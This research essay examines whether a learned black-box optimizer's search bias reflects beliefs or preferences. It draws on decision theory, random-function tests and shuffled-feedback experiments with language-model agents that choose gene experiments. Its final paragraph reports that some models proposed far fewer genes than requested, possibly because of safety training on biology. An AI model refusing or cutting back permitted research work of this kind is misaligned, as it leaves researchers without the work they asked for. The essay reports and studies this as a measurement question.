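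Larger comparisons change many things at once. *MetaBox-v2* (2025), a platform for comparing learned and classical black-box optimizers, tests them on ten-input synthetic functions that resemble the training functions, and also on noisy 30-input functions, protein problems, drone problems and the tuning of machine-learning models. *MetaBox-v2* reports that classical evolutionary methods remained reliable on the unfamiliar problems, while the learned optimizers "appear to overestimate their generalization potential". One learned optimizer did well on functions like those in training but badly on the protein problems.

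*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from an evaluation by Ma and colleagues, in which learned policies failed on unfamiliar types of functions while classical algorithms did not. These results fit the idea that learned optimizers keep looking where the best points were in training, but they would also fit an optimizer that takes steps of the wrong size or cannot handle noise. Protein problems differ from the training functions in much more than the location of the best point.

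*JEPA as a Transferable Optimizer* (Debnath and Roy Choudhury, 2026) describes a failure that does seem to involve location. Its learned optimizer, JEPA-PS, tunes the parameters of simple controllers in simulated environments. On a pendulum-balancing task, JEPA-PS scored only 27.9, while a version of CMA-ES, a hand-designed evolutionary method, scored 890. The paper's tests suggest that JEPA-PS had trouble finding the high-scoring region in the first place.

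The cause need not be a learned preference. JEPA-PS starts from random points, and a hand-written step then places each new query relative to the average of the recent ones. This may keep the search close to where it began. (The influence of the scores also varied a lot between tasks: shuffling them reduced performance by 37 percent on one task and had no measurable effect on another.)

Designers can also try to prevent location preferences during training. Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, moved the best point of every training function by a random amount of up to 5 in each direction, so that no location was better than another on average. They also limited what the network receives. Their optimizer keeps a current centre m, samples candidate points xⱼ around it, and moves the centre towards the good ones:

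m ← (1 − a) m + a Σ wⱼ xⱼ

The step size a and the weights wⱼ come from a trained network. To compute the weights, the network receives only information about the scores, such as each candidate's rank, and not the candidates' locations. The weights add up to 1. If someone shifts the function and the starting centre by the same amount s, the scores stay the same, and the new centre shifts by exactly s as well. (This assumes that the step size does not depend on location either. The network computes it from the step number and momentum-like statistics, which track how the search has been moving.)

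Lange and colleagues trained the network on functions with at most ten inputs, and it then worked on problems with thousands. Training on a wider variety of functions also improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks. But with few queries, the search may not get far from where it starts.

Kobiolka and colleagues also varied the location of the best point in training, by placing the bottom of each simple bowl at random. They rescale every new problem so that its search region has the same size and is centred on zero, because learned policies otherwise fail even on functions with familiar shapes but different scales. Rescaling would carry any learned preference for the centre over to each new problem, as a preference for the middle of whatever search region the user has chosen.

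Removing location information also discards useful knowledge. An optimizer that never learns where good points tend to be cannot learn to start with a learning rate near 0.001, as most practitioners already know to do, and it may use much of a 50-query budget searching for that region.

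## Can an observer tell a belief about points from a preference for them?

Optimizers P and Q chose different second queries because P lowered its expectation for all of region A after a bad score there. If P had believed the points in A were less correlated, it would have stayed there longer. If it had believed they were unrelated, a bad score at one would have left its expectation for the others at 0.6, and it would have stayed in A, as Q does.

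An observer who records only the queries and scores cannot tell P's odd belief from Q's preference, however many queries she records. P always expects more from A than from B, and Q's bonus of 0.068 always keeps it in A. If they break ties in the same way, both keep querying the same new points in A, whatever the oracle returns.

If A were small, P and Q would eventually behave differently. Once P had queried every point in A, it would move to B, because repeating a noiseless query cannot improve on the best score so far. Q would query a point in A again to get the bonus. Even then, the observer could explain Q's behavior by a belief, such as a belief that scores in A change over time.

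### Probability times value

Economists and statisticians have studied a general version of this problem. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person ranks her options by expected utility:

Σ π(s) u(c(s))

Here π(s) is her probability for state s of the world, c(s) is the outcome of the option in that state, and u is the utility of the outcome. But an outcome may be worth more to her in one state than in another. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, shows what happens if we allow for this. Pick any positive number γ(s) for each state, within fixed limits, and replace her probabilities and utilities by

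π̂(s) = π(s) γ(s) / E[γ] and û(c, s) = u(c) / γ(s)

where E[γ] is the average of γ under her original probabilities. The factor γ(s) cancels in the product of the two, so the expected utility of every option is divided by the same number, E[γ], and her ranking of the options does not change. Her choices therefore reveal the product of probability and utility, but not how to divide it.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory produces a single set of probabilities, but only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni objects that no choice could refute this assumption. In 1987, the statistician Herman Rubin found that even very weak axioms of rational choice lead to expected utility without separating the utility from the prior.

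For a black-box optimizer, the state is the whole function behind the oracle. Suppose there are only two possible functions, one with a peak on the left and the other with a peak on the right. Each peak scores 1, a point in the middle scores 0.6 on both functions, and everything else scores 0. An optimizer with one query chooses the left. Here are two explanations:

| | It expects the left peak | It cares more about the left peak |
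|---|---|---|
| Probability of left peak, right peak | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Value of a score of 1 on each function | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Value of querying the left | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Value of querying the middle | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Value of querying the right | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each value in the last column is twice the one in the column before, so both explanations predict the same choice from any set of options. Extra queries would not distinguish the two explanations. If the left scores 0, both rule out the left peak, and the optimizer goes right. Unlike Q's bonus, a preference of this kind responds to bad scores exactly as a belief would.

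Meta-training could easily produce such a case. Suppose half the training functions have a peak of height 3 on the left and half have a peak of height 1 on the right. If training rewards the average score, it favors starting on the left just as it would if left peaks were three times as common as right peaks and all peaks were equally high.

### What if only the scores matter?

The simplest way to recover beliefs from choices is to assume, as Savage did, that a score has the same value on every function, and that nothing else has value. Under these assumptions, choosing the left over the middle in the last example shows that the optimizer gives the left peak a probability above 0.6, and Q must have some strange belief about A.

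This assumption decides the dispute in advance by defining every search bias as an expectation. A defender of the deflationary argument needs to show that the optimizer values only the scores. Programmers trained it on scores, which is some evidence, but the maze agent learned to look for red things even though it was trained on a reward for finding doors.

### What if the beliefs are known?

Observers can also assume they know a person's beliefs and infer her preferences. Sandholtz, Miyamoto and colleagues (2021) did this with 28 people in *Inverse Bayesian Optimization*. In each round, the person looked for an invisible target on a nine-inch disc on a screen. She started at the centre and could click at most 0.2 inches from her last click. After each click she got a score, which was higher the closer she was to the target. Rounds lasted 3 to 10 clicks, and everyone played at least 228 rounds.

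Sandholtz and colleagues studied the second click. The first click shows whether the score rises or falls in one direction, but not how it changes at right angles to that direction. If the score went up, a person who continues the same way is exploiting what they know, rather than turning to explore. The program also varied how steeply the scores rose between rounds, so nobody could work out the missing direction from the first score.

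Sandholtz and colleagues then looked for the acquisition function that best fitted each subject's turns, allowing for some random variation. The candidates were expected improvement, the probability of any improvement, and an upper confidence bound, which rates a point by an optimistic estimate of its score. To fit these, the researchers needed to know what each subject expected. Because the subjects knew how the scoring worked, the researchers assumed that every subject treated the scores near the last click as a tilted plane, with no direction favoured in advance. They describe this step as crucial for separating subjects' beliefs from their acquisition functions.

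Many people turned more sharply than they would have by following any of the three formulas. Adding a minimum turning angle to the formulas, with different values after gains and losses, improved the total log-likelihood on held-out rounds from −2,036 to −1,709 (higher is better). Whatever their first score was, nine people tended to exploit and six explored a lot. Several others reacted differently to gains and losses.

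Five people also strongly favoured one side when they turned. Four usually turned right, one of them an estimated 92 percent of the time, and the fifth usually turned left. The model treats this as a habit because it assumes that everyone considers both sides equally promising. But another analyst could assume that the first four people expected the target to be on the right, which would explain the same clicks. The turns themselves do not favour either account. (The habit cost them nothing on average, since the program placed the targets at random.)

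In simulations where the true acquisition function was known, the method worked well if that function's type was among the candidates. Its 95 percent credible regions contained the true function in 83 to 99 percent of runs. When Sandholtz and colleagues removed the true type from the candidates, more data tended to make the method settle on a wrong type. Observing many queries therefore does not protect against a wrong assumption about the optimizer.

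The method should be easier to apply to a trained network in one way, because an engineer can run the same weights thousands of times and return any scores she likes. But she cannot explain the rules of the task to a recurrent network and assume that it has the right beliefs. If she assumes that its beliefs match the training functions, she is assuming that training taught it accurate expectations.

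MetaBO seems to avoid this difficulty because an observer can inspect its Gaussian process. Suppose Q has the same design. After the bad score, its Gaussian process predicts a score of 0.23 in A and 0.50 in B. An engineer could raise the predicted score in B by hand without changing anything else. Q would switch to B only when that prediction reached about 0.55, so it stays in A even when its predicted score there is 0.3 lower than in B.

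This looks like a preference only if all of Q's beliefs are in the Gaussian process. The network that rates the points could have learned that the Gaussian process is usually too pessimistic about A, and the bonus could be a correction for that. MetaBO's first query near 0.2 in the toy experiment relied on this kind of knowledge, which was in the ratings and not in the Gaussian process. So assuming that the Gaussian process contains every belief favours the critic, just as assuming that only scores matter favours the defender.

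### What if the observer changes the information?

Relevant information should change an optimizer's beliefs but need not change its preferences. Economists use this idea to study discrimination. An employer might reject applicants from some group because he dislikes them or because he expects them to do worse at the job. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes work by Jay Lu that tries to tell these cases apart by varying how much the decision-maker knows. Lu (2019) proves in *Bayesian Identification* that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people make each choice under two levels of information, if one level is strictly more informative than the other. A single level is enough if the observer knows exactly how the information relates to the states.

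An observer could test a black-box optimizer on many functions and vary the number or noisiness of the scores it has before its next query. This would reveal a bonus like Q's if the observer also knew how the optimizer interprets the scores. But if P believes that points in A are unrelated, it learns no more from a hundred more scores from A than from one.

The two-peak example is even harder, because both explanations predict the same query after any set of scores. How often the optimizer makes each choice could help tell them apart, but only if scores occur about as often as the optimizer expects. An observer who picks the functions herself controls how often each score occurs, so those frequencies no longer reflect the optimizer's beliefs. She could instead draw functions from the meta-training distribution, but then she has to assume that the optimizer's beliefs match it.

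One could also ask what the optimizer would do if its beliefs were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes axioms that connect a person's actual preferences to those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. Suppose the optimizer is a language model, and the prompt states that left and right peaks are equally likely. If it went left because it expected the peak there, it should now be indifferent between the two, but if it cares three times as much about left peaks, it should still go left. This test assumes that the model accepts the stated probabilities and that the prompt changes nothing else.

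The 1983 proposal also has a theoretical weakness. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, it relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it does not guarantee a unique answer. The paper develops a different set of axioms that does guarantee one.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adds an event to the problem, chosen so that the person has no stake in it once the state is known. Her beliefs about this event in each state are enough to work out her beliefs about the states. Most learned optimizers only choose queries, so they have no obvious way to bet on such an event. An observer would also have to show that the optimizer has no stake in the event, which raises the same kind of question.

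### Does the simplest explanation settle it?

The belief that made P stay in A may seem contrived, so perhaps an observer should just choose the simplest explanation of the queries. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work in general. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which defines what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. If π now stands for the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then

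p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching the agent in more situations cannot help. Any reward function fits, because the planner might ignore it and produce π regardless. At least three of the possible pairs are absurd but very simple:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner just follows π.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
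- The agent wants to avoid everything it does, but its planner always picks the worst action.

For a learned optimizer, π is the rule for choosing the next query based on past scores. The pairs describe the optimizer as having no goal, as wanting to make exactly the queries it makes, or as wanting to avoid those queries.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can build each of the absurd pairs from π, and another can compute π from any pair that fits, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the absurd ones. By the same reasoning, reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length. Describing an optimizer as wanting high scores and searching well is about as simple as describing it as wanting low scores and searching perversely.

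They also argue that the sensible description of an agent is more complex than the absurd ones. For humans, it would have to specify the size of every bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. This part of the argument is weaker, because the sensible description could be complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior, in which case the absurd ones would have no advantage. A similar argument would also seem to imply that physicists can't find laws of nature, since they could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. But the result about reversing the signs does not depend on this part.

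Learned optimizers are an easier case than humans because engineers know the training criterion and the training functions. Given these facts, it is absurd to suppose that the optimizer wants low scores. They help less with Q, since training functions with good points in A could have produced either a bonus for A or an optimistic belief about A.

Armstrong (2020) says in *Learning human preferences* that the result is not a case for radical scepticism. An observer can make progress by adding what the 2017 paper calls normative assumptions, for example that a certain error is a bias and not something the agent wants. He hopes that a few labelled examples will be enough to separate beliefs, preferences and biases, but he also describes a pessimistic case in which the three are too entangled for this.

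Biases are a third possible explanation for an optimizer that stays in A. Suppose it believes that points in A have a correlation of 0.9 but updates only a ninth as much as it should after each score. After a score of 0.2, its expectation for the next point falls from 0.6 to 0.56, the same as if it believed in a correlation of 0.1 and updated correctly. It stays in A because it updates too little, even though it has no preference for A and its belief about the correlation may be right.

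### Could looking inside the network settle it?

P and Q can make the same queries, but their forecasts differ. After the bad score, P, which believes the points are unrelated, expects 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. Q expects 0.23 in A and 0.50 in B. An engineer who could read these forecasts would see that only Q stays in the region where it expects a lower score.

Forecasts are easy to find in some designs, such as NAF+, which has a separate network that predicts scores. The comparison that replaces a learned query rule with expected improvement leaves the forecasts unchanged. This replacement would keep P in A and send Q to B. Such evidence is strongest when programmers trained the forecasts to be accurate, because that is a reason to call them beliefs. MetaBO's ratings don't meet this condition, because their training rewarded only the searches they led to.

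A recurrent network has no separate forecast, but an engineer could train a small model, called a probe, to predict the score at a point in B from the network's hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about that score. To check whether the network uses this information, she could edit the hidden state to represent a higher score and see whether the next query moves to B. If large changes to the represented score had no effect, that would suggest a preference like Q's, though the edit might have missed the part of the state that the network uses.

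Researchers can sometimes work out what a trained network computes. Von Oswald and colleagues did so for small transformers, but they could compare the weights with a known formula, a step of gradient descent. No such formula distinguishes a belief from a preference. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that even a perfect model of a brain might not help without a rule for reading beliefs and preferences from it.

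Engineers could test such a rule on networks whose training they control. They could train some on functions that are higher in A, and others on functions that are the same everywhere, with extra reward for querying A. A good rule should be able to use the weights to tell the two groups apart. In Armstrong's pessimistic case, however, the rule would make large mistakes on networks unlike its examples.

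The network may also have no separate belief and preference for an observer to find. Training changes the weights only through their effect on what the training criterion rewards. If the criterion rewards only the queries, the network need not store probability and value separately when their product is enough to choose the next point. In the example where left peaks were three times as high, it might store only a strong tendency to start on the left. An engineer could measure this tendency, but the weights would not determine whether it was a belief that the peak is probably on the left or a greater concern for peaks on the left.

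## Where does the search go when the scores carry no information?

A belief about a region and a preference for it can lead an optimizer to make the same queries. An experimenter can still separate both from the influence of the scores by returning scores that carry no information about where the good points are and recording where the optimizer searches. Any pattern in the queries must then come from the weights, the hand-written parts of the program, or the description of the task.

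She can do this by replacing the whole function with random numbers, or by keeping a real function and shuffling or withholding its scores.

### A function with nothing to find

In the random-function test, the oracle returns a random number between 0 and 1 for every query, regardless of which point is queried. The numbers are independent, so no region is better than any other and past scores don't help predict future ones.

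No strategy can beat another on such a function. However the optimizer picks its n points, the scores are n independent draws from the same distribution. Each query is therefore the best of the search with probability 1/n, and the expected best score is

n / (n + 1)

With 100 queries, performance is about 0.99 for every optimizer, good or bad, so the optimizers can differ only in where their best point lies.

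If an optimizer treats all regions alike, its best points should be evenly spread over many runs. If we swap the function's values between two regions of equal size, the new function is as likely as the original, and the optimizer would swap its queries too. Its best point must therefore fall in each region equally often. If this holds for every such pair of regions, the best points are uniformly distributed.

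Suppose instead that an optimizer makes 80 of its 100 queries in a central square that covers a quarter of the search region, whatever the scores. Its best point will be in that square in 80 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent for an unbiased optimizer. A hundred runs would be more than enough to notice the difference.

A search that moves in small steps sometimes steps outside the region. If the program moves the point back to the nearest edge, best points will pile up along the edges, even without anything like a preference for edges.

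Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2015), in *Structural Bias in Population-Based Algorithms*, used random functions to study genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization. These are hand-written methods that keep a population of candidate points and repeatedly produce new candidates from it. Both families showed what they call structural bias, a search bias that comes from the algorithm and not from the function, and larger populations made it stronger.

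Uneven distributions can show, for example, a pull to the centre, a pull to the edges or clusters at particular values. An earlier toolbox used 39 statistical tests to detect them. *Deep-BIAS* (van Stein, Vermetten and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to recognise the type of bias from the final points. Van Stein and colleagues applied it to 336 optimization algorithms and found several types of bias, especially a pull to the centre and a tendency to settle on a limited set of values. A programmer can therefore unintentionally write a strong search bias into an algorithm, without any meta-training.

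Nobody seems to have published this test for a learned black-box optimizer, although it would be easy to run. We can predict part of the result for the recurrent network of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues. With five parallel workers, its first five queries are always the same, and one of them would have the best score in 5 percent of searches that make 100 queries. The network of TV and colleagues starts at a random point, but it trained on functions with central peaks, so its later queries might move towards the centre.

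High scores are equally common everywhere on a random function, so an optimizer that starts in the region it prefers soon finds good scores there, and nothing in those scores favours searching elsewhere. A test on random functions would therefore detect the preference without showing whether bad scores could overcome it. Random functions are also unlike those used in most meta-training, where nearby points tend to have similar scores. The network might behave strangely on random functions even if it behaves normally on every function that a user would care about.

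### Shuffling the outcomes of gene experiments

A permuted-feedback test stays closer to ordinary use. The optimizer searches a real function, but before it receives its history of points and scores

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

the experimenter reassigns the scores among the points at random. The history contains the same points and the same scores as before, but a high score no longer indicates a good point. If the optimizer does equally well with the shuffled history, its success does not depend on which points scored well.

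Researchers have mainly used this test on language models that propose biology experiments. In these experiments, biologists switch off genes to see which ones change a particular property of a cell, such as its output of an immune signal. Genes with a large enough effect are called hits. Testing every gene takes too long, so biologists test a batch and use the results to choose the next one. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language-model agent that chooses the batches.

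Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether this agent learns from the results. They used five datasets with measurements for more than 18,000 genes each, so a program could look up the outcome of any experiment. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. In the shuffled version, they randomized the measured values and the labels marking which genes were hits. They ran each version five times.

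The table gives the average number of hits across the five datasets. Choosing genes at random finds 30.3.

| Language model | Hits with true outcomes | Hits with shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Shuffling did not lower the average performance of any of the three models, and the shuffled version found more hits in 9 of the 15 individual comparisons. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models choose genes based on prior knowledge rather than the experimental results.

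The outcomes did contain usable information about other genes, and so did the model's internal representations of the genes, but the agent failed to combine the two. Gupta and colleagues checked this with linear UCB, a simple statistical method. They gave it the list of numbers that represents each gene inside a language model, and it used the true outcomes to choose which genes to test next. With Qwen's representations, it found 54.0 hits on average, about twice as many as the agent running on Qwen.

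The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most striking, because the model's choices clearly reflected some information about the genes, yet seeing the outcomes did not improve them. But Gupta and colleagues could not reproduce the agent's published performance with this model. On one dataset the agent found 31.6 hits instead of the 60.7 its developers had reported, possibly because the model had changed in the meantime. The paper also tests Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, but it compares true and shuffled outcomes only for the three models in the table. That is a narrow basis for its general claim that language models trained in the usual way cannot design experiments from feedback in the prompt.

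### Do newer models use the outcomes?

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got the opposite result. Their data come from microscope images of cells in which one gene has been switched off. Software measures thousands of features of each image, and a gene is a hit if switching it off significantly changes a chosen feature. The agent tested 100 of about 8,000 genes in each of ten rounds. Wainrib and colleagues ran ten searches for each of ten features.

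| Condition | Average number of hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Language model without outcomes | 20.4 |
| Language model with shuffled outcomes | 18.4 |
| Language model with true outcomes | 29.3 |

The model found 10.9 more hits with true outcomes than with shuffled ones. The abstract's difference of 13.0 is between the shuffled version and a more elaborate agent, which also received details of each gene's other effects and kept a written list of hypotheses. The model's advantage over the version without outcomes grew from round to round, as expected if it was learning from the outcomes.

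The agent often learned a simple pattern. Many proteins work in groups, so when one member's gene was a hit, the agent tested the others. The program also helped by adding to the prompt the most common first letters of successful genes' names, since related genes often have similar names. The gain from true outcomes should therefore be credited to the whole system, including this hand-written rule that points out part of the pattern.

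The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained much less from the outcomes. It found 20.1 hits without them and 21.8 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. About 45 percent of the genes it proposed were not in the library of available experiments, compared with 9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. That share rose from zero in the first round to about 60 percent by the sixth. The missing genes were real and often from the right families, but the program could not test them and replaced them with random ones. A model might therefore draw a sensible conclusion from the outcomes and still get no benefit from it. Wainrib and colleagues caution that the newer model may be better in other ways too, so fewer invalid proposals may not explain the whole improvement.

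In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) compared more models on more varied experiments. They collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, experiments that use gene-editing tools to change the activity of many genes and record which changes matter. They kept 20 recent screens for testing. Each search again had ten rounds of 100 genes. They withheld the outcomes instead of shuffling them, so the model knew which genes it had already tested but not which were hits.

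The main measure is the enrichment factor, the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random choice. An enrichment factor of 4 means four times as many hits as expected by chance.

| Language model | With hit labels | Without hit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 |

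All five models did worse without the labels, which counts against a general claim that language models ignore feedback. But the losses were only 7 to 12 percent, so the models achieved most of their performance without knowing the result of any experiment.

The choice of test screens probably exaggerates this. Edwards and colleagues used only screens where a strong language model could predict some hits from the description alone, so prior knowledge was bound to be useful. On screens where the description is less helpful for predicting hits, the outcomes might matter more, or the models might do badly.

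The three studies differ in their models, experiments, prompts and controls, so they do not show exactly why Gupta and colleagues found no effect. The poor result for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that model weakness is part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Qwen3.6-27B, the weakest model in the CRISPR comparison, still made some use of the labels.

### A learned optimizer trained to use its history

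*Biology-in-the-loop* also describes a learned optimizer in the narrower sense, a small transformer called AssayFormer. It was trained on 1,349 past screens, and its weights stay fixed during a new one. It receives a description of the screen and the hit labels so far, and rates every untested gene. The program then tests the 100 highest-rated genes.

Some genes are hits in many different screens, often because most cells die without them, so an optimizer can find hits without any feedback. Edwards and colleagues tried a method that ranks genes by how often they were hits in past screens and works down the list, ignoring new outcomes. It reached an enrichment factor of 2.87, better than Qwen3.6-27B with full feedback. Of the hits it found, 99 percent were genes that most cells need. Good results alone therefore do not show that an optimizer follows the scores.

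To discourage such habits, Edwards and colleagues rewarded AssayFormer only for hits beyond those that a version without history would find. The reward in round t was

rₜ = (hits chosen with the history) − (hits chosen without it)

where a frozen copy of the network made the second choice from the same untested genes. A network that ignores the history and chooses as the frozen copy does earns nothing on average, however many hits it finds. (It could still earn something by improving its general ranking of genes, at least until the researchers updated the frozen copy, which they did every 25 passes through the training data.)

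The network trained with this reward reached 4.83, compared with 4.29 for a version that Edwards and colleagues rewarded for its final enrichment factor. About 41 percent of the hits the network found were genes that most cells need, so it relied on these genes much less than the fixed list did. It did relatively poorly without any hit labels, but gained considerably more from them than the language models did.

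In one screen, Edwards and colleagues compared AssayFormer's choices for the fourth round with and without the outcomes of the first three. Those three rounds had found 24 hits among 300 genes. The batch chosen with those outcomes contained 11 hits, compared with 7 in the batch chosen without them.

The training criterion can therefore encourage a learned optimizer to rely on the oracle's feedback or leave that reliance unrewarded, just as it can favor either total score or best score. Among optimizers of ordinary numerical functions, the closest comparison is the JEPA-PS shuffling test, which gave different results on different tasks.

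Language models and AssayFormer also seem to complement each other. Language models did well in the first rounds, when knowledge of biology matters most, and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started slowly and kept improving. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, the combination reached 5.67, better than either alone.

### One decision at a time

The number of hits depends on many decisions in a row, so it only indirectly measures whether a model uses the scores. *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) also looks at single decisions.

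Their optimizer, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose twelve settings, including the learning rate, for adapting a neural network that predicts how fluids and other physical systems change over time. Each search had 20 trials. The language model found better settings than random search in all 36 comparisons, and better ones than the Bayesian method TPE in 35. As with the gene experiments, these results could come from good guesses or from good use of the scores.

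Before seeing any score, the model typically proposed settings that beat about 92 percent of randomly chosen ones. These first proposals depended on the description of the task. Their median learning rate was 0.001 when Chan and Mora Jimenez described an advection equation, and 0.0005 when they described Burgers' equation or gave no description. The actual task made no difference, because the model had not yet tried anything.

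To test the use of scores, they took a search that had already run, stopped it at some point, and reassigned the scores among the settings tried so far. Then they asked the model for its next proposal and measured how far it was from the original one. For two proposals a and a′, the distance is

d(a, a′) = (1/12) × (sum of differences in the eight numerical settings + number of differences in the four categorical ones)

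with every numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Switching to a different type of learning-rate schedule, for example, adds 1/12, or about 0.083. Doubling the learning rate adds only about 0.008, because the permitted values span a factor of 1,000.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some distance would appear even if the scores had no effect. Chan and Mora Jimenez therefore made a second version of each prompt that kept the scores in place but changed their notation, for example from 0.0129 to 1.29e-2. Changing the notation had no more effect than repeating the original prompt. Compared with changing the notation, reassigning the scores increased the median distance by 0.085, roughly as much as changing one categorical setting would. The distance increased in all 18 searches they examined.

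Reassignment affected some settings much more than others. The model changed the number of prediction steps used in training in about 50 percent of proposals after reassignment, compared with 14 percent when it received the same prompt again. It hardly ever changed the optimization algorithm in either case, possibly because it had a fixed preference for one algorithm or because the scores gave no reason to switch.

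Chan and Mora Jimenez found that the model's next proposal depends on which settings scored well. They did not continue the searches after changing the scores, so their experiment does not show that this dependence improved the final result. A model that moved away from good settings would also change its proposal when the scores were shuffled.

An experiment can also shuffle the feedback to only one part of a system. In *FGSS-BO*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) built an optimizer in which a language model writes hypotheses about the search, such as that lowering a certain setting will help, and revises them as results arrive. Another part of the system predicts each candidate's score from past results, and the system normally makes the final choice by expected improvement. They compared true feedback with feedback shuffled for the hypotheses only. True feedback led to a better final score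 on average, while shuffled feedback led to a better average over the course of the search. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

FGSS-BO may still use its scores, because the part that predicts scores had the true history and could have steered the search well even if the hypotheses were useless. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a real effect. A test of the whole system would have to shuffle the scores everywhere the system uses them.

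### Three measures that can disagree

These experiments use at least three measures of whether an optimizer depends on its scores: whether the next query changes, whether the final result changes, and whether the optimizer does better than it would with no feedback.

A change in the scores can change an optimizer's next query without affecting how well it performs. For example, an optimizer could seed a random number generator with the digits of the latest score and query whatever point comes out. Any change to the score would change the next query, but the optimizer would do no better than random search, whether the scores were true or shuffled.

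Shuffling the feedback can change an optimizer's final result even if true feedback doesn't help it. Suppose an optimizer finds 20 hits when it is given true outcomes, 20 when it is given none, and 12 when it is given shuffled ones. It finds 8 fewer hits with shuffled outcomes because it follows false leads, but it finds no more with true outcomes than with none.

On one of the ten features in the study by Wainrib and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 14.3 hits with true outcomes, 12.8 without outcomes and 7.6 with shuffled ones. Of the 6.7-hit difference between true and shuffled outcomes, only 1.5 hits came from the benefit of true feedback, and the other 5.2 came from the harm of false feedback. On another feature, the model found 43.1, 17.0 and 12.5 hits, so true feedback added 26.1 hits and false feedback removed only 4.5. A study that compares only true and shuffled outcomes cannot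 separate the benefit of true feedback from the harm of false feedback.

Feedback can also help an optimizer whose choices don't change when the labels are shuffled. Suppose it uses only the share of hits in the last batch, and moves to a new family of genes when that share is low. Shuffling the labels within a batch doesn't change that share, so the optimizer makes the same choices. Without the labels, it would have no basis for timing its moves and would probably find fewer hits.

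Withholding the scores changes the form of the input, so a network that has always received a score after each query may behave strangely and may do badly for that reason alone. Shuffled scores keep the usual form. It is safest to test the network with true, shuffled and missing scores, as Wainrib and colleagues did.

### What do the results mean for the deflationary argument?

The narrower deflationary argument, which covers only goals about which points are good, requires the search to follow the scores. A search that follows the scores must change its next query when they change, but the optimizer with the random number generator shows that this change alone is not enough. A change in the final result is stronger evidence, since the argument is about where the search ends up. The best evidence is that the optimizer does better with feedback than without it, because this shows that it uses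 the scores in the right direction.

An optimizer can gain clearly from the scores and still have a search bias. In the study by Wainrib and colleagues, the agent found 18.3 more hits than random choice. It found 9.4 of these without any outcomes, and true outcomes added the other 8.9. In the CRISPR comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 91 percent of its advantage over random choice without labels. These systems follow the scores and also have strong expectations.

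Without informative scores, however, a language model's search can still be guided by the task description as well as by its weights. Someone who asks it for genes that protect cells from a certain drug has told it what to look for, and it can pursue that aim without seeing a single result. It uses biology learned in training to pursue a target set by the user. The recurrent network of Chen, Hoffman and colleagues receives no such description, so the same insensitivity to scores in that network would damage the deflationary argument much more.

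An experimenter could test whether a model relies more on the user's description or the oracle's scores by describing one screen and returning the outcomes of another. A model that kept testing genes suited to the description after many rounds of failures would be giving the description more weight than the scores. That might be a serious defect in an optimizer, but it would not be a goal learned in training.

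### Incapacity or a rival goal?

An optimizer that ignores its scores is a counterexample to the claim that an optimizer's target comes from the oracle. But ignoring the scores does not show that it has some other target, since it may be unable to use them.

Qwen-2-7B in the study by Gupta and colleagues is a likely example. When given the true outcomes, it found fewer hits on average than random choice, and it did worse than random on three of the five datasets. The simplest explanation is that a small model could not use a long list of gene names and outcomes to choose a good next batch. It might instead have favored some other kind of gene, but nothing in the results suggests which kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different problem, because many of the experiments it proposed were not available.

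Ignoring the scores can also be reasonable. An optimizer that models the points as unrelated, like one version of optimizer P, should make the same choices after the scores are shuffled. Linear UCB's success on some of the same gene data shows that this assumption would have been wrong there, but an optimizer can make that mistake without having a goal of its own.

A model could still have a fixed preference among queries, and the CRISPR experiments may contain an example. Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus often proposed far fewer than the 100 genes requested. Edwards and colleagues suggest that safety training on biological topics may be the reason. This is only a guess, but if it is right, training has made these models avoid certain queries whatever the oracle would return, presumably as the developers intended. That would be a clear case of a choice among queries that the scores do not control.

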